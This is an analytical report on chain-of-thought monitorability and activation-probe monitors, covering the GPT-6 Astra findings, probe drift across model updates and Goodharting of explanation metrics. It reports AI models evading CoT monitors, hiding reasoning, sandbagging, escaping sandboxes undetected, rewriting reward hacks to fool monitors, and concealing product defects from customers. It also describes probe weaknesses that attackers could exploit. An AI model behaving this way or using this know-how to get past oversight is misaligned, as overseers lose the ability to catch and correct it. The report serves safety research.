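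On the direct tests, Astra scored lower than Sol at most CoT lengths. OpenAI traced most of the gap to short or empty CoTs that left out the evidence a monitor needs. When it compared longer CoTs of equal length, the gap mostly disappeared in three sets of tasks but remained in two. In those two, the change OpenAI introduced shifted Astra's answers, but the CoT gave a reason that seemed unrelated to that change.

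Whether to match the scores by length depends on their purpose. Matching helps explain the decline, since it suggests that Astra's reasoning is about as revealing as Sol's when Astra writes enough of it. But an operator who runs Astra at medium effort gets its usual short CoTs, and at that setting Astra scored lower in almost every set of tasks. The unmatched scores are therefore the relevant ones for charting how well a deployed system can be overseen.

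Astra scored higher than Sol when the monitor saw only actions and outputs. This was a partial compensation in two sets of tasks, where Astra's final answers more often cited the influence that OpenAI had introduced. In another set, Astra scored higher only because it was worse at hiding a violation that OpenAI had told it to commit. OpenAI found that several other differences came from mistakes by the monitor or disagreements between the monitor and the grader. Without a manual reading of the transcripts, all of these differences would look like changes in the model.

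### Evidence from models told to evade

Most of the evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed it to misbehave and hide it. In these tests, Astra was much better than Sol at evading monitors that read only the CoT, and it sometimes avoided triggering the most urgent alerts in OpenAI's production system. Monitors that also had access to its actions usually did far better than CoT-only monitors, since a destructive action is often enough to reveal misbehavior. They did badly when Astra deliberately underperformed on a test, because deliberate errors can look just like accidental ones.

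These results show what Astra can do when told to, but little about how often it would do so unprompted. In a test slightly closer to unprompted behavior, OpenAI told Astra to attack a planted target but did not tell it to hide. The CoT monitor caught every successful attack. When OpenAI added only that a monitor was reading the CoT, Astra wrote much less, sometimes nothing, and the monitor missed some attacks. In a separate test of deliberate underperformance, the same kind of notice made little difference.

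This matters for any series of monitorability scores, because the score may depend on what the model believes about its audience. OpenAI also directly asked Astra to be more or less monitorable while it cheated on coding tasks. Astra could lower its monitorability but not raise it, while Sol's barely changed. A model that can only lower its monitorability couldn't easily inflate its test score, but it could write normally during the test and less openly afterwards, so the published score would be too high.

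### Better alignment, measured partly through the CoT

OpenAI released Astra despite these findings because it judged the model to be better aligned, meaning more likely to respect its users' and developers' intentions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), written for the launch, presents this judgment alongside the findings. The two are compatible, since a model can misbehave less often and still be harder to catch when it does.

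However, they are not independent. The 54,218 simulated tasks came from OpenAI employees' use of its coding agent, and OpenAI checked them for misbehaviour by judging the model's CoT. If Astra's CoTs contain less incriminating information, this monitor could raise fewer flags even if the model behaved just as badly. That can't explain the whole improvement, because the attacks on the planted target were actions, and their rate fell from 55.4% to zero. In simulated workplaces, the rate of harmful outcomes such as unauthorised transactions also fell, from 18.8% to 3.4%.

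A model that suspects it is being tested may also behave better than it would in real use. Astra's CoT showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI still counted about 57% fewer serious flags for Astra after excluding the cases in which either model's CoT showed suspicion, but this doesn't remove cases in which a model was suspicious and didn't write it down. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found signs of suspicion in 41.1% of Astra's runs at one effort setting. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

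As monitorability falls, evidence of good alignment becomes harder to interpret. If measured alignment improved over several releases while monitorability declined, the results for the last release would be less reassuring than those for the first, even if both trends were smooth.

### The dispute over causes

OpenAI wrote in the system card that it was fairly confident that significant direct grading of chains of thought (CoTs) had not caused the change, and quite confident that the rise in controllability was not specifically due to architecture changes. It found that controllability rose along with models' capability without a CoT. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first-named author, who was by then at OpenAI, described the decline as a by-product of more intelligent models.

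Critics suspected that the decline was caused by recurrent depth, a technique in which a model passes information through the same layers several times before it writes a token. The suspicion has a clear theoretical basis, because the argument from necessity depends on a limited number of steps between tokens, and recurrent depth adds steps. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a post on the forum LessWrong, doubts OpenAI's claim that the technique had little or nothing to do with the decline. Another LessWrong post, *Astra is hard to monitor*, praises OpenAI's statements in general but argues that they play down how much monitorability has been lost.

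In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a broader study that OpenAI published on 10 November, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) examined what drives the two indirect indicators. No-CoT capability improved with some architecture changes and with lower perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text before any further training. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could both raise controllability. The researchers call the two indicators imperfect proxies, but conclude that together they suggest that models become harder to monitor through their CoT as developers scale them up.

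Both sides could be partly right. OpenAI's September statement about architecture concerned controllability, while the November study links architecture to no-CoT capability. Most of the measured decline in Astra's monitorability came from short and empty CoTs, as one would expect from a model that can do more without writing out its reasoning. A change in architecture could therefore have contributed to the decline even if it had no effect on controllability. How much it contributed is unclear.

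The effects of reinforcement learning show the risk of projecting these indicators forward. In March, it sharply reduced the controllability of a small OLMo model, but in Astra, controllability rose during the same stage of training. A developer who had relied on the OLMo result would have expected more training to make CoTs more trustworthy.

Falling perplexity may be the most troubling cause, because lowering perplexity is the main aim of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects evidence that a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with the finished model's no-CoT capability, and asks every leading developer to publish the relationship. A correlation across models can't separate the effect of perplexity from that of other improvements made at the same time. But if the link is causal, developers may have no mistake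 to undo, and ordinary progress will keep making the CoT less necessary.

### December 2026: the UK AI Security Institute's trend report

AISI had predicted a decline before Astra's release. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how oversight of AI might change. AISI then tracked the relevant properties in its tests of unreleased models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

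*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that without written reasoning, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got past about 6 minutes. AISI's September figure for Astra was 30.9 minutes, so the estimate for a single model moved by about a third in three months. AISI had cautioned in September that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. The jump from earlier models is far larger than this uncertainty, but a change of a few minutes between two future releases might fall within it.

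AISI also found that recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their CoTs, although they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The models were again given explicit instructions, and the report includes no figures on how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

Another test involved attempts to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor had access only to the agent's actions. In the most weakly protected sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. The 45% excludes refusals, which made up 64% of the model's runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of all runs there ended in an undetected escape.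 Both figures are useful, because the second also reflects how often a model is willing to try, and tracking only the first would miss an increase in willingness.

The decline extends beyond OpenAI. According to Ifeng, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its predecessors. The starting point may also have been worse than OpenAI's March results suggested. Cheng (2026) reports in an informal forum comment, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has higher controllability than any current model, and that nobody noticed at its release because the test didn't exist yet. If so, the steep rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra applies to OpenAI's models, not to the whole industry.

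AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to disguise or requires long reasoning. In the sandbox test, the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. But AISI sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### What outsiders can measure

Outsiders who depend on summaries of the CoT may not always receive them. During AISI's tests of Astra in September, up to 80% of the summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks. AISI warned that this could undermine monitoring based on them. A bank that charted how often its monitor found suspicious reasoning might see the rate fall because it was receiving fewer summaries. It should record the share of missing summaries next to that rate.

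Even the full CoT is becoming harder to read. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than its predecessors, with more unclear phrases. AISI could usually follow the reasoning, but it had preliminary evidence that the text became less legible in the later turns of long tasks, where agents do much of their work. AISI had too little time to run its monitoring tests on agents, so it made no claim about Astra's overall monitorability.

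Published scores could fill part of this gap, but they are still incomplete. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers disclose four indicators: how natural the CoT is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much the CoT improves on other evidence. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none disclosed all four.

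There is also no agreed score at which a developer must act. OpenAI wrote in the Astra card that it would not accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations. Gizmodo pointed out that OpenAI did not explain how it would define the limit.

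## How probe readings hold up after deployment

When a model writes a short or empty chain of thought, a text monitor has little to analyse. A probe still produces a score because it uses the model's internal activations, which exist whether or not the model writes anything. But that score can change even when the behaviour the probe should detect stays the same.

### From activations to an alarm

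A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations. In the version that Shire and Kim tested, the score of a prompt x is

s(x) = w·z(x) + b

Here z(x) is the list of activations at one layer of the model, averaged over the prompt's tokens and rescaled so that each activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training prompts. The vector w holds one weight per activation, and b is a constant. The probe flags the prompt if s(x) reaches a threshold T.

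To train such a probe, Shire and Kim ran 4,000 labelled prompts, half harmful and half benign, through a language model and saved the activations. Logistic regression then found the w and b that best separated the two groups. Training the probe doesn't change the language model. The threshold, T, comes from a separate set of benign prompts. With 1,000 of them and a target of 1% false alarms, T is close to the tenth-highest score.

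Setting an alarm threshold takes more data than one might expect. In one of Gao's tests, the monitor had a respectable AUC of 0.874, but there were only 23 independent negative cases for calibration, so Gao did not set a threshold, even for a 10% false-positive rate. If none of the 23 cases had triggered an alarm, the true false-positive rate could still have been as high as about 12%, at 95% confidence.

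### Information the model may not use

Gao cautions that the information a probe finds may have had no effect on the output. Suppose a bank's language model rates loan applications, and a probe can predict an applicant's ethnicity from the model's activations. The model may have inferred ethnicity from a name or address without using it in the rating. Feature attributions and chains of thought are at least meant to explain the output, so a probe reading is a weaker kind of explanation than either.

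Probes can be much better at identifying what a prompt is about than at predicting what the model will do. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, activations from a Llama model revealed a prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.999. The best probe for the model's later behaviour had an AUC of 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the most common outcome. A high score for "harmful intent" may therefore describe the request well but reveal little about how the model will respond. An accurate description of the request can still be enough for an operator who only wants to block harmful requests.

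### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their findings informed the probes that Google runs in public versions of Gemini. Probes are attractive mainly for their low cost, since they reuse activations that the model has already computed. Checking every request with a second language model could double the cost of the service, while these probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language-model classifier.

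The researchers trained the probes on short prompts and on conversations with several turns. They chose the thresholds using short prompts only, and counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack. For the tests, they added three kinds of input that were not in the training data: prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), and attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories.

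| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 7.6% | 38.5% |
| Maximum over short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
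| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

Averaging token scores fails on long prompts because the many harmless tokens dilute the scores of the harmful ones. If each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores +10 and every other token scores −2, a prompt with 100 other tokens averages +4. A prompt of 900,000 tokens containing the same request averages −1.999, almost the same as a prompt with no attack. Taking the highest-scoring token avoids this dilution, but a long prompt also has more harmless tokens that might score high by chance. The version with 20 heads, which adds up 20 such maxima, flagged 82.1% of harmless long prompts.

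Kramár and colleagues chose a compromise that averages scores within ten-token windows and takes the highest average. Its weighted error across all tests was 2.64%, compared with 6.18% for the linear probe and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending the least certain 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars are wide. Attacks rewritten as stories remained a serious weakness.

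The long-prompt failure would badly mislead anyone who charted the linear probe's alerts. If users of a coding service began pasting in whole code repositories, alerts would fall sharply even if just as many users were asking for help with attacks. The data used to set the threshold contained no long prompts, so it would not have revealed the problem.

### Reflection AI's cyber-misuse probe

In November 2026, the AI company Reflection AI published the Iris Cyber Probe (ICP) for its language model Beam (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). The probe updates its score at every token and keeps a running memory of earlier tokens, so it can raise an alert in the middle of an answer. Its training data consisted of 52,387 conversations from automated attacks, real deployments and outside vendors, mostly long sessions in which an agent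 used tools. A language-model judge divided the conversations into chunks, such as a single request or action, and labelled about a million chunks as harmful or harmless.

The main test used 6,282 other conversations, with thresholds chosen to flag at most 5% of the harmless conversations in a validation set. ICP detected 93.1% of harmful chunks. The language model Kimi K3, given the text and instructions describing the same cyber policy, detected 72.7%.

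Part of this lead comes from how the researchers set the thresholds. The 5% limit applied to whole conversations, and ICP flagged 10.8% of harmless chunks, compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. ICP still did better when the researchers compared the two at equal false-positive rates, over a range of rates. But the lead nearly disappears when the task is only to find conversations that contain some harm, of which ICP detected 94.1% and Kimi K3 92.6%. ICP may also have benefited from learning the judge's particular standards, since the same judge labelled the training and test data.

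Alfano and colleagues also replayed recorded attacks on Beam. The share of attempts that succeeded without an alert fell from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the result doesn't show how well ICP would resist an attacker who adapted to it. The study also doesn't show how the probe would perform on other kinds of harm, in other companies' systems, after an update to Beam, or against a model that deliberately evades monitoring.

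### The same threshold on different traffic

ICP's false-positive rate depended heavily on where the conversations came from, even though the probe, the model and the thresholds stayed the same.

| Source of harmless conversations | Flagged by ICP |
|---|---|
| Public coding sessions (SWE-chat) | 0.56% |
| Reflection AI's synthetic attack campaign | 2.48% |
| Deployment data | 6.93% |
| Handshake, a data vendor | 9.64% |
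| Gray Swan, a security-testing company | 19.30% |

The Gray Swan figure is very uncertain, with a standard error of 8.6 percentage points, but the other differences are still large. If 10% of a service's harmless traffic resembled the deployment data and the rest resembled the coding sessions, ICP would flag about 1.2% of that traffic. If the share resembling the deployment data grew to 30%, ICP would flag about 2.5%, roughly doubling the alert rate without any increase in misuse.

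More varied training data helps with such shifts. When Alfano and colleagues trained ICP on synthetic conversations alone, it scored 0.698 on deployment and vendor data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they trained it on a similar number of chunks from all the sources, it scored 0.836, and its score on the synthetic conversations fell by only 0.007. An operator can also chart each kind of traffic separately, so that a change in the mix isn't mistaken for a change in behaviour.

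### Hardware and numerical precision

Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A graphics processor may change the order when it handles 16 requests at once instead of 4. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different activations depending on how busy the server is. Number formats with fewer bits round more coarsely and make the differences larger.

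In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, each under one configuration, and tested them under others. The configurations used batches of 4, 8 or 16 requests and one of three number formats. The table shows how often a probe classified the same example differently under two configurations.

| Where the probe read the activations | All cases | Same generated text | Different generated text |
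|---|---|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding alone almost never changed a verdict. Most changes occurred because the model had written different text, so a changed verdict isn't necessarily an error. When two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical difference can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer follows from that choice. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, changing the batch size changed the first generated token for 2.1% of prompts. By the 20th token, the two runs differed in 25% of cases.

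These changes largely cancel out in a monthly average. At the 20th token, 6,671 verdicts changed in one direction and 6,813 in the other, and average accuracy moved by 0.31 percentage points. The changes matter more to an investigator who reruns a flagged conversation and finds that the alert has disappeared. Khatri therefore recommends reporting, instead of overall accuracy, how often individual verdicts agree.

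An operator can remedy this fairly simply by using software that gives the same result for every batch size, or by running the finished text through the model again in a fixed configuration before applying the probe. In float32, a more precise format, changing only the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts. But one of the three models, Gemma-3-4B, produced invalid values in float16, so Khatri had to discard those results.

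The probes in this study classified film reviews and spam, and Khatri expects safety probes with strict false-alarm limits to be more sensitive. Shire and Kim found little sensitivity in one such probe, a harmfulness probe with a 1% target for false positives. When they ran one Mistral model on two types of graphics processor, activations were identical at only 1 of 17 layers, but the probe's false-positive rate changed by less than a third of one percent of its value.

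### When the model changes and the probe doesn't

Model updates can have a much larger effect. Suppose the scores of benign prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 2.33 gives 1% false alarms. The scores of harmful prompts have a mean of 3 and the same spread, so the probe detects 75% of them. Then an update raises every score by 0.5.

Before the update, a benign prompt had to score at least 2.33 to trigger an alarm. The update raises every score by 0.5, so benign prompts that previously scored at least 1.83, about 3.4% of them, now trigger one. The table also shows an update that lowers every score by 0.5.

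| Change to every score | False alarms per million benign prompts | Harmful prompts detected | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 75% | 0.983 |
| Up by 0.5 | 34,000 | 88% | 0.983 |
| Down by 0.5 | 2,400 | 57% | 0.983 |

Neither shift changes the AUC. The relative effect on false alarms is larger under stricter limits. The same upward shift would multiply false alarms by about 2.5 at a 5% target and by about 4.8 at a 0.1% target.

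Real updates produce both kinds of failure. In the worst case Shire and Kim found, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% after Mistral turned a base model into one that follows instructions. Detection of harmful prompts also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%. A later Mistral update had the opposite effect, cutting false positives by more than 90% and detection from 73.8% to 36.5%, although the AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. An operator might have mistaken the resulting drop in alerts for a drop in harmful prompts.

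The study covers 18 comparisons, two of which repeat an update on a second dataset. The first nine mostly turned base models into instruction-following ones, and the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of them. The other nine mostly updated models that already followed instructions. Among these, the rate at least doubled in two and at least halved in one. The two groups also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not explain the difference.

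Training a model to be safer can make a safety probe flag more benign prompts as harmful. Shire and Kim trained one Mistral model on safety data for 25 steps, and the probe's false-positive rate at the worst-affected layer rose to 21 times its target. The same amount of training on general instruction data raised it to 1.6 times the target. They ran each kind of training only once, but suggest that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side the probe treats as harmful.

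Updates change the spread of the scores as well as their average. In the worked example, if the spread of benign scores also grew by 20%, the false-positive rate would rise to 6.4% instead of 3.4%. Shire and Kim made 63 comparisons at various layers. The changes in average and spread together accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of them, compared with 73.0% for the change in average alone.

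### Updates that also damage the ranking

Some updates do lower the AUC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) froze probes for two open-weight models and tested the probes after 12 kinds of model update. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory, the AUC fell by at least 0.05 in only 1.9% of tests. After LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights, it fell by at least that much in 43% of tests. In about 14%, it dropped below 0.70, which Duan treats as unusable.

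The damage depended strongly on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, probes for personal information had a large drop in AUC in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that distinguish unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them. Probes retrained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC, so the model usually still contained the information the probes needed, but represented it in a way that the old probe weights no longer matched.

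Duan's proposed repair, realignment, needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, learns a map from the new activations back to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped activations. This repaired the AUC in all 111 cases that needed it, but a repaired AUC doesn't guarantee a correct false-positive rate. When Shire and Kim tried realignment on 27 updates and fine-tunes, the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one way of fitting the map, and in 13 with another.

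### Resetting the threshold

Recalibrating the threshold is simpler. The operator runs stored benign prompts through the updated model and resets T using their new scores. In the worked example, T would move from 2.33 to 2.83, bringing false alarms back to 1% and detection back to 75%. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for each of their first nine comparisons, and the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target.

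The same prompts can show whether a reset is necessary. Shire and Kim looked for updates that had at least doubled or halved the false-positive rate at a given layer. Counting the stored prompts above the old threshold identified 93.6% of these cases and gave a false warning in 11.4% of the others. A check based on Duan's AUC criteria identified only 1.9%.

The stored prompts must be representative. After an update from Phi-3-mini to Phi-3.5-mini, two small Microsoft models, false alarms on the main test set rose by only 17%. But the probe flagged harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as those in the XSTest dataset, about 2.2 times as often as before. An operator who cares about such prompts needs to test the probe on them separately.

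The stored prompts must also be benign. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the threshold depends on roughly the ten highest scores. If an attacker adds ten harmful prompts that score very high, the threshold rises above every benign prompt's score. Shire and Kim found that detection then fell to between 0.6% and 1.7%. Calibrating on live traffic carries a similar risk, because an increase in harmful requests can raise the threshold.

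### Which numbers can be compared across versions

An operator can compare a frozen probe's AUC across model versions if the labelled prompts stay the same. The AUC of a *retrained* probe belongs on a separate chart because it measures whether the new model's activations still contain the information. It can stay high while the deployed probe fails.

Raw scores and thresholds don't carry over from one version to the next. A score of 2.5 may be rare among benign prompts in one version and common in the next, so the operator has to measure the false-positive and detection rates again after every update. The share of live traffic that the probe flags is comparable across versions only if the operator has checked the threshold and the mix of traffic is similar.

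Detection rates before and after a model update can be compared once the operator resets the threshold to give the same false-positive rate, and this can reverse the apparent trend. In the Mistral update with the most false alarms, detection at the old threshold rose from 39.6% to 79.1%. After Shire and Kim reset the threshold to allow 1% false alarms again, detection was 35.1%, slightly lower than before the update.

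## What happens when explanation metrics become targets

A metric can become misleading because people try to improve it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A faithfulness rate, for example, is useful because models that explain themselves accurately tend to score well. But a model can also score well by habitually mentioning every remark in the prompt. A developer who tries to raise the score may strengthen this habit without making the explanations more accurate.

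A model trained on an evaluation may learn to do well on it in a narrow way, so the result no longer reflects how the model behaves in comparable situations. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting" in a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview.

Measuring alone does not cause this. If a bank runs the planted-hint test every month and files the results, the model's weights stay exactly as they were. Optimisation pressure arises only when some process favours models that score well, which can happen in four ways:

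- A developer uses the score as a reward in training.
- A developer uses the score to choose among checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training) or among pieces of training data.
- A company ties release decisions or staff bonuses to the dashboard, so people look for ways to raise the number.
- A developer trains only on the model's outputs, but the effects spill over into the reasoning or activations that the metric measures. This can happen even if nobody ever looks at the score.

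The amount of pressure matters too. Anthropic took transcripts of reward hacks, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is scored, and asked Mythos Preview to rewrite them so that a monitor would be less likely to detect them. After one rewrite, the monitor still rated every hack as severe. After up to 50 attempts, with access to the monitor's reasoning between rounds, it rated about 40% of the hacks as less than severe. Anthropic considers the 50-attempt setting unrealistically hard because Anthropic doesn't train against this monitor. A developer who trained against its monitor would give the model far more than 50 attempts.

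### Choosing the best of ten checkpoints

Picking the checkpoint with the highest score can inflate the reported score even if no model ever trains on the metric. Suppose a developer has ten checkpoints that all acknowledge planted hints 60% of the time, and tests each one on 500 different cases. The standard error of each score is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the developer will report roughly 63.4%, about 3.4 points too high.

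If the checkpoints' true rates differ, selection also brings a real gain. If those rates have a standard deviation of 2.2 points as well, the winner will look about 4.8 points better than the average checkpoint but will be only 2.4 points better.

This error can create a false trend. If the developer chooses among 10 checkpoints for one release and 100 for the next, the inflation grows from 3.4 to 5.5 points, and the chart shows a 2-point improvement between two equally faithful models. Retesting the chosen checkpoint on fresh cases removes the inflation. But if that checkpoint scored highest because it habitually mentions professors' opinions, it will also score well on fresh cases with professor hints, and only a different kind of test would reveal the problem.

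Korbak and colleagues propose that developers might go back to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls, which is a mild form of this selection. The pressure can also reach later models through training data. Anthropic discloses that some of Mythos Preview's training data came from earlier models' transcripts, and that the filters applied to these transcripts had access to the chain of thought (CoT). Those earlier models had learned from still older ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. A model can therefore learn to produce clean-looking reasoning even if its own training never rewarded it.

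### Targets for people

When a release depends on a score, staff may change the measurement instead of the model. In Young's comparison, changing only the judging method made a difference of 13 percentage points, so a team could reach a target by switching methods without anyone being dishonest. Anthropic also warns that repeatedly adjusting training in response to an evaluation can have much the same effect as training on it, especially if the team can adjust many things.

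Showing users the full CoT can add to the pressure. Users could report problems in it, but developers worried about their reputation or legal liability might then train the CoT to look safe. Korbak and colleagues take no position on whether developers should show it to users.

### Penalising visible bad intentions

The best-known warning about using these signals in training comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker and colleagues penalised a model for bad intentions visible in its chain of thought. According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), training of this kind can teach a model to keep misbehaving while its chain of thought reveals less.

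This is what we would expect from the incentives. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up a plan to cheat or by leaving the plan out of its CoT. As long as cheating is still rewarded, leaving the plan out brings more reward. On a dashboard, the share of CoTs with visible bad intentions would fall, which would look like a success. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026) warns against this reading in its title.

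Anwar and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so they could try to repair it. They trained the model on short programming tasks to pass the tests it could see while evading a CoT monitor. Hidden tests showed that 86.3% of the programs from the checkpoint they selected were hacks. The monitor flagged 1.4% of these hacks and 2.9% of the other programs, so an alert was weak evidence that a program was not a hack. Because they deliberately chose a checkpoint that concealed its hacks, this result doesn't show how often such training leads to concealment.

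Pressure on the CoT can damage it even when that pressure has nothing to do with honesty. In a second experiment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for shorter responses, as a developer might do to save money. A language model rated each CoT from 0 to 4 on how much of the necessary reasoning it contained and how easy it was to follow. On difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps.

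A developer can also train a model whose feature attributions look acceptable even though it relies on features that people would reject. *Neural Chameleons* (McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues, 2025) showed that language models can learn to evade probes, including probes not used in their training.

### Spillover from training on outputs

OpenAI has tried to avoid this problem by not supervising its models' reasoning. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), explains in *An Alien Mind* that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide its reasoning in the CoT. He writes that OpenAI hid the CoT of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it.

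There can still be an indirect incentive, because the same weights produce the CoT and the final answer. Training that changes how a model writes its answers can also change how it writes its reasoning. The research note *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes a test in which a model has to work out whether an object will activate a detector, and researchers penalise it for using the word "detector" in its final output. If the word also becomes rarer in the CoT, where it carries no penalty, then training on the output has changed the reasoning too. Anwar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hadida and colleagues in which a model learned concealment from training on outputs, and the concealment generalised to unseen tasks.

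A bank with good intentions could cause such spillover. Suppose it trains its loan assistant never to mention ethnicity in letters to applicants. The assistant might also stop mentioning ethnicity in its CoT, even if ethnicity still affects its ratings. A monitor that searches the CoT for such mentions would then report an improvement.

Training on text about monitoring can have a similar effect without any reward. Haskins and colleagues used synthetic documents to teach GPT-OSS-120B to conceal product defects from customers. They then trained it on documents about a CoT monitor and the threat of a shutdown if it detected concealment. Although these documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, the model's reasoning became less open about the concealment. When Anwar and colleagues repeated the procedure, the model denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about defective products,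 and a monitor caught 39.5% of those denials. This experiment used documents written for the purpose, but real descriptions of monitors could also end up in training data.

The rule against supervising reasoning is also becoming harder to apply. Pachocki writes that models increasingly mix reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and that developers have to supervise many of these messages. He lists this as one reason OpenAI can rely less and less on CoT monitoring, a decline already visible in GPT-6 Astra.

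### Graders that saw the reasoning by accident

Developers have also broken the rule by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had given the code that calculates rewards access to the CoT in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. These episodes involved operating graphical interfaces, office tasks, or a small set of science and mathematics tasks. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

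Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* notes that Opus 4.6 had already had a separate, much smaller exposure. It argues that auditing 100 random reward calculations would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of episodes were affected, such an audit would have missed that error only about once in 4,000 tries. It would almost certainly have missed the smaller error, which affected less than 0.01% of episodes. To catch the smaller error, Redwood suggests an automated test that changes only the CoT and checks whether the reward changes.

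In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes newer estimates that Anthropic published in August 2026. The share of training episodes with exposed CoTs was 5.1% for Mythos Preview, 2.7% for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 1.4% for Opus 4.7, and below 0.3% for Opus 4.6 and 4.8. These figures may change again, because Anthropic had believed it had removed almost every source of exposure and then found more.

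It is unclear how much harm the exposure did. Anthropic wrote in the earlier report that it did not know whether the exposure had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Among transcripts with long CoTs, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time, up from about 0% for previous models. According to thezvi, Anthropic concluded by August that the exposure had substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, but saw no evidence that its CoT had become less faithful. The rise on SHADE-Arena alone doesn't prove that the exposure damaged monitorability, since a more capable model might also be better at keeping secrets.

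OpenAI similarly disclosed in 2026 that language models grading some of its models' work during training had been able to read the CoT. This affected 1.5% of training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Redwood had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently preventing such pressure on the CoT, which shows how hard this pressure is for outsiders to detect from a model's behaviour.

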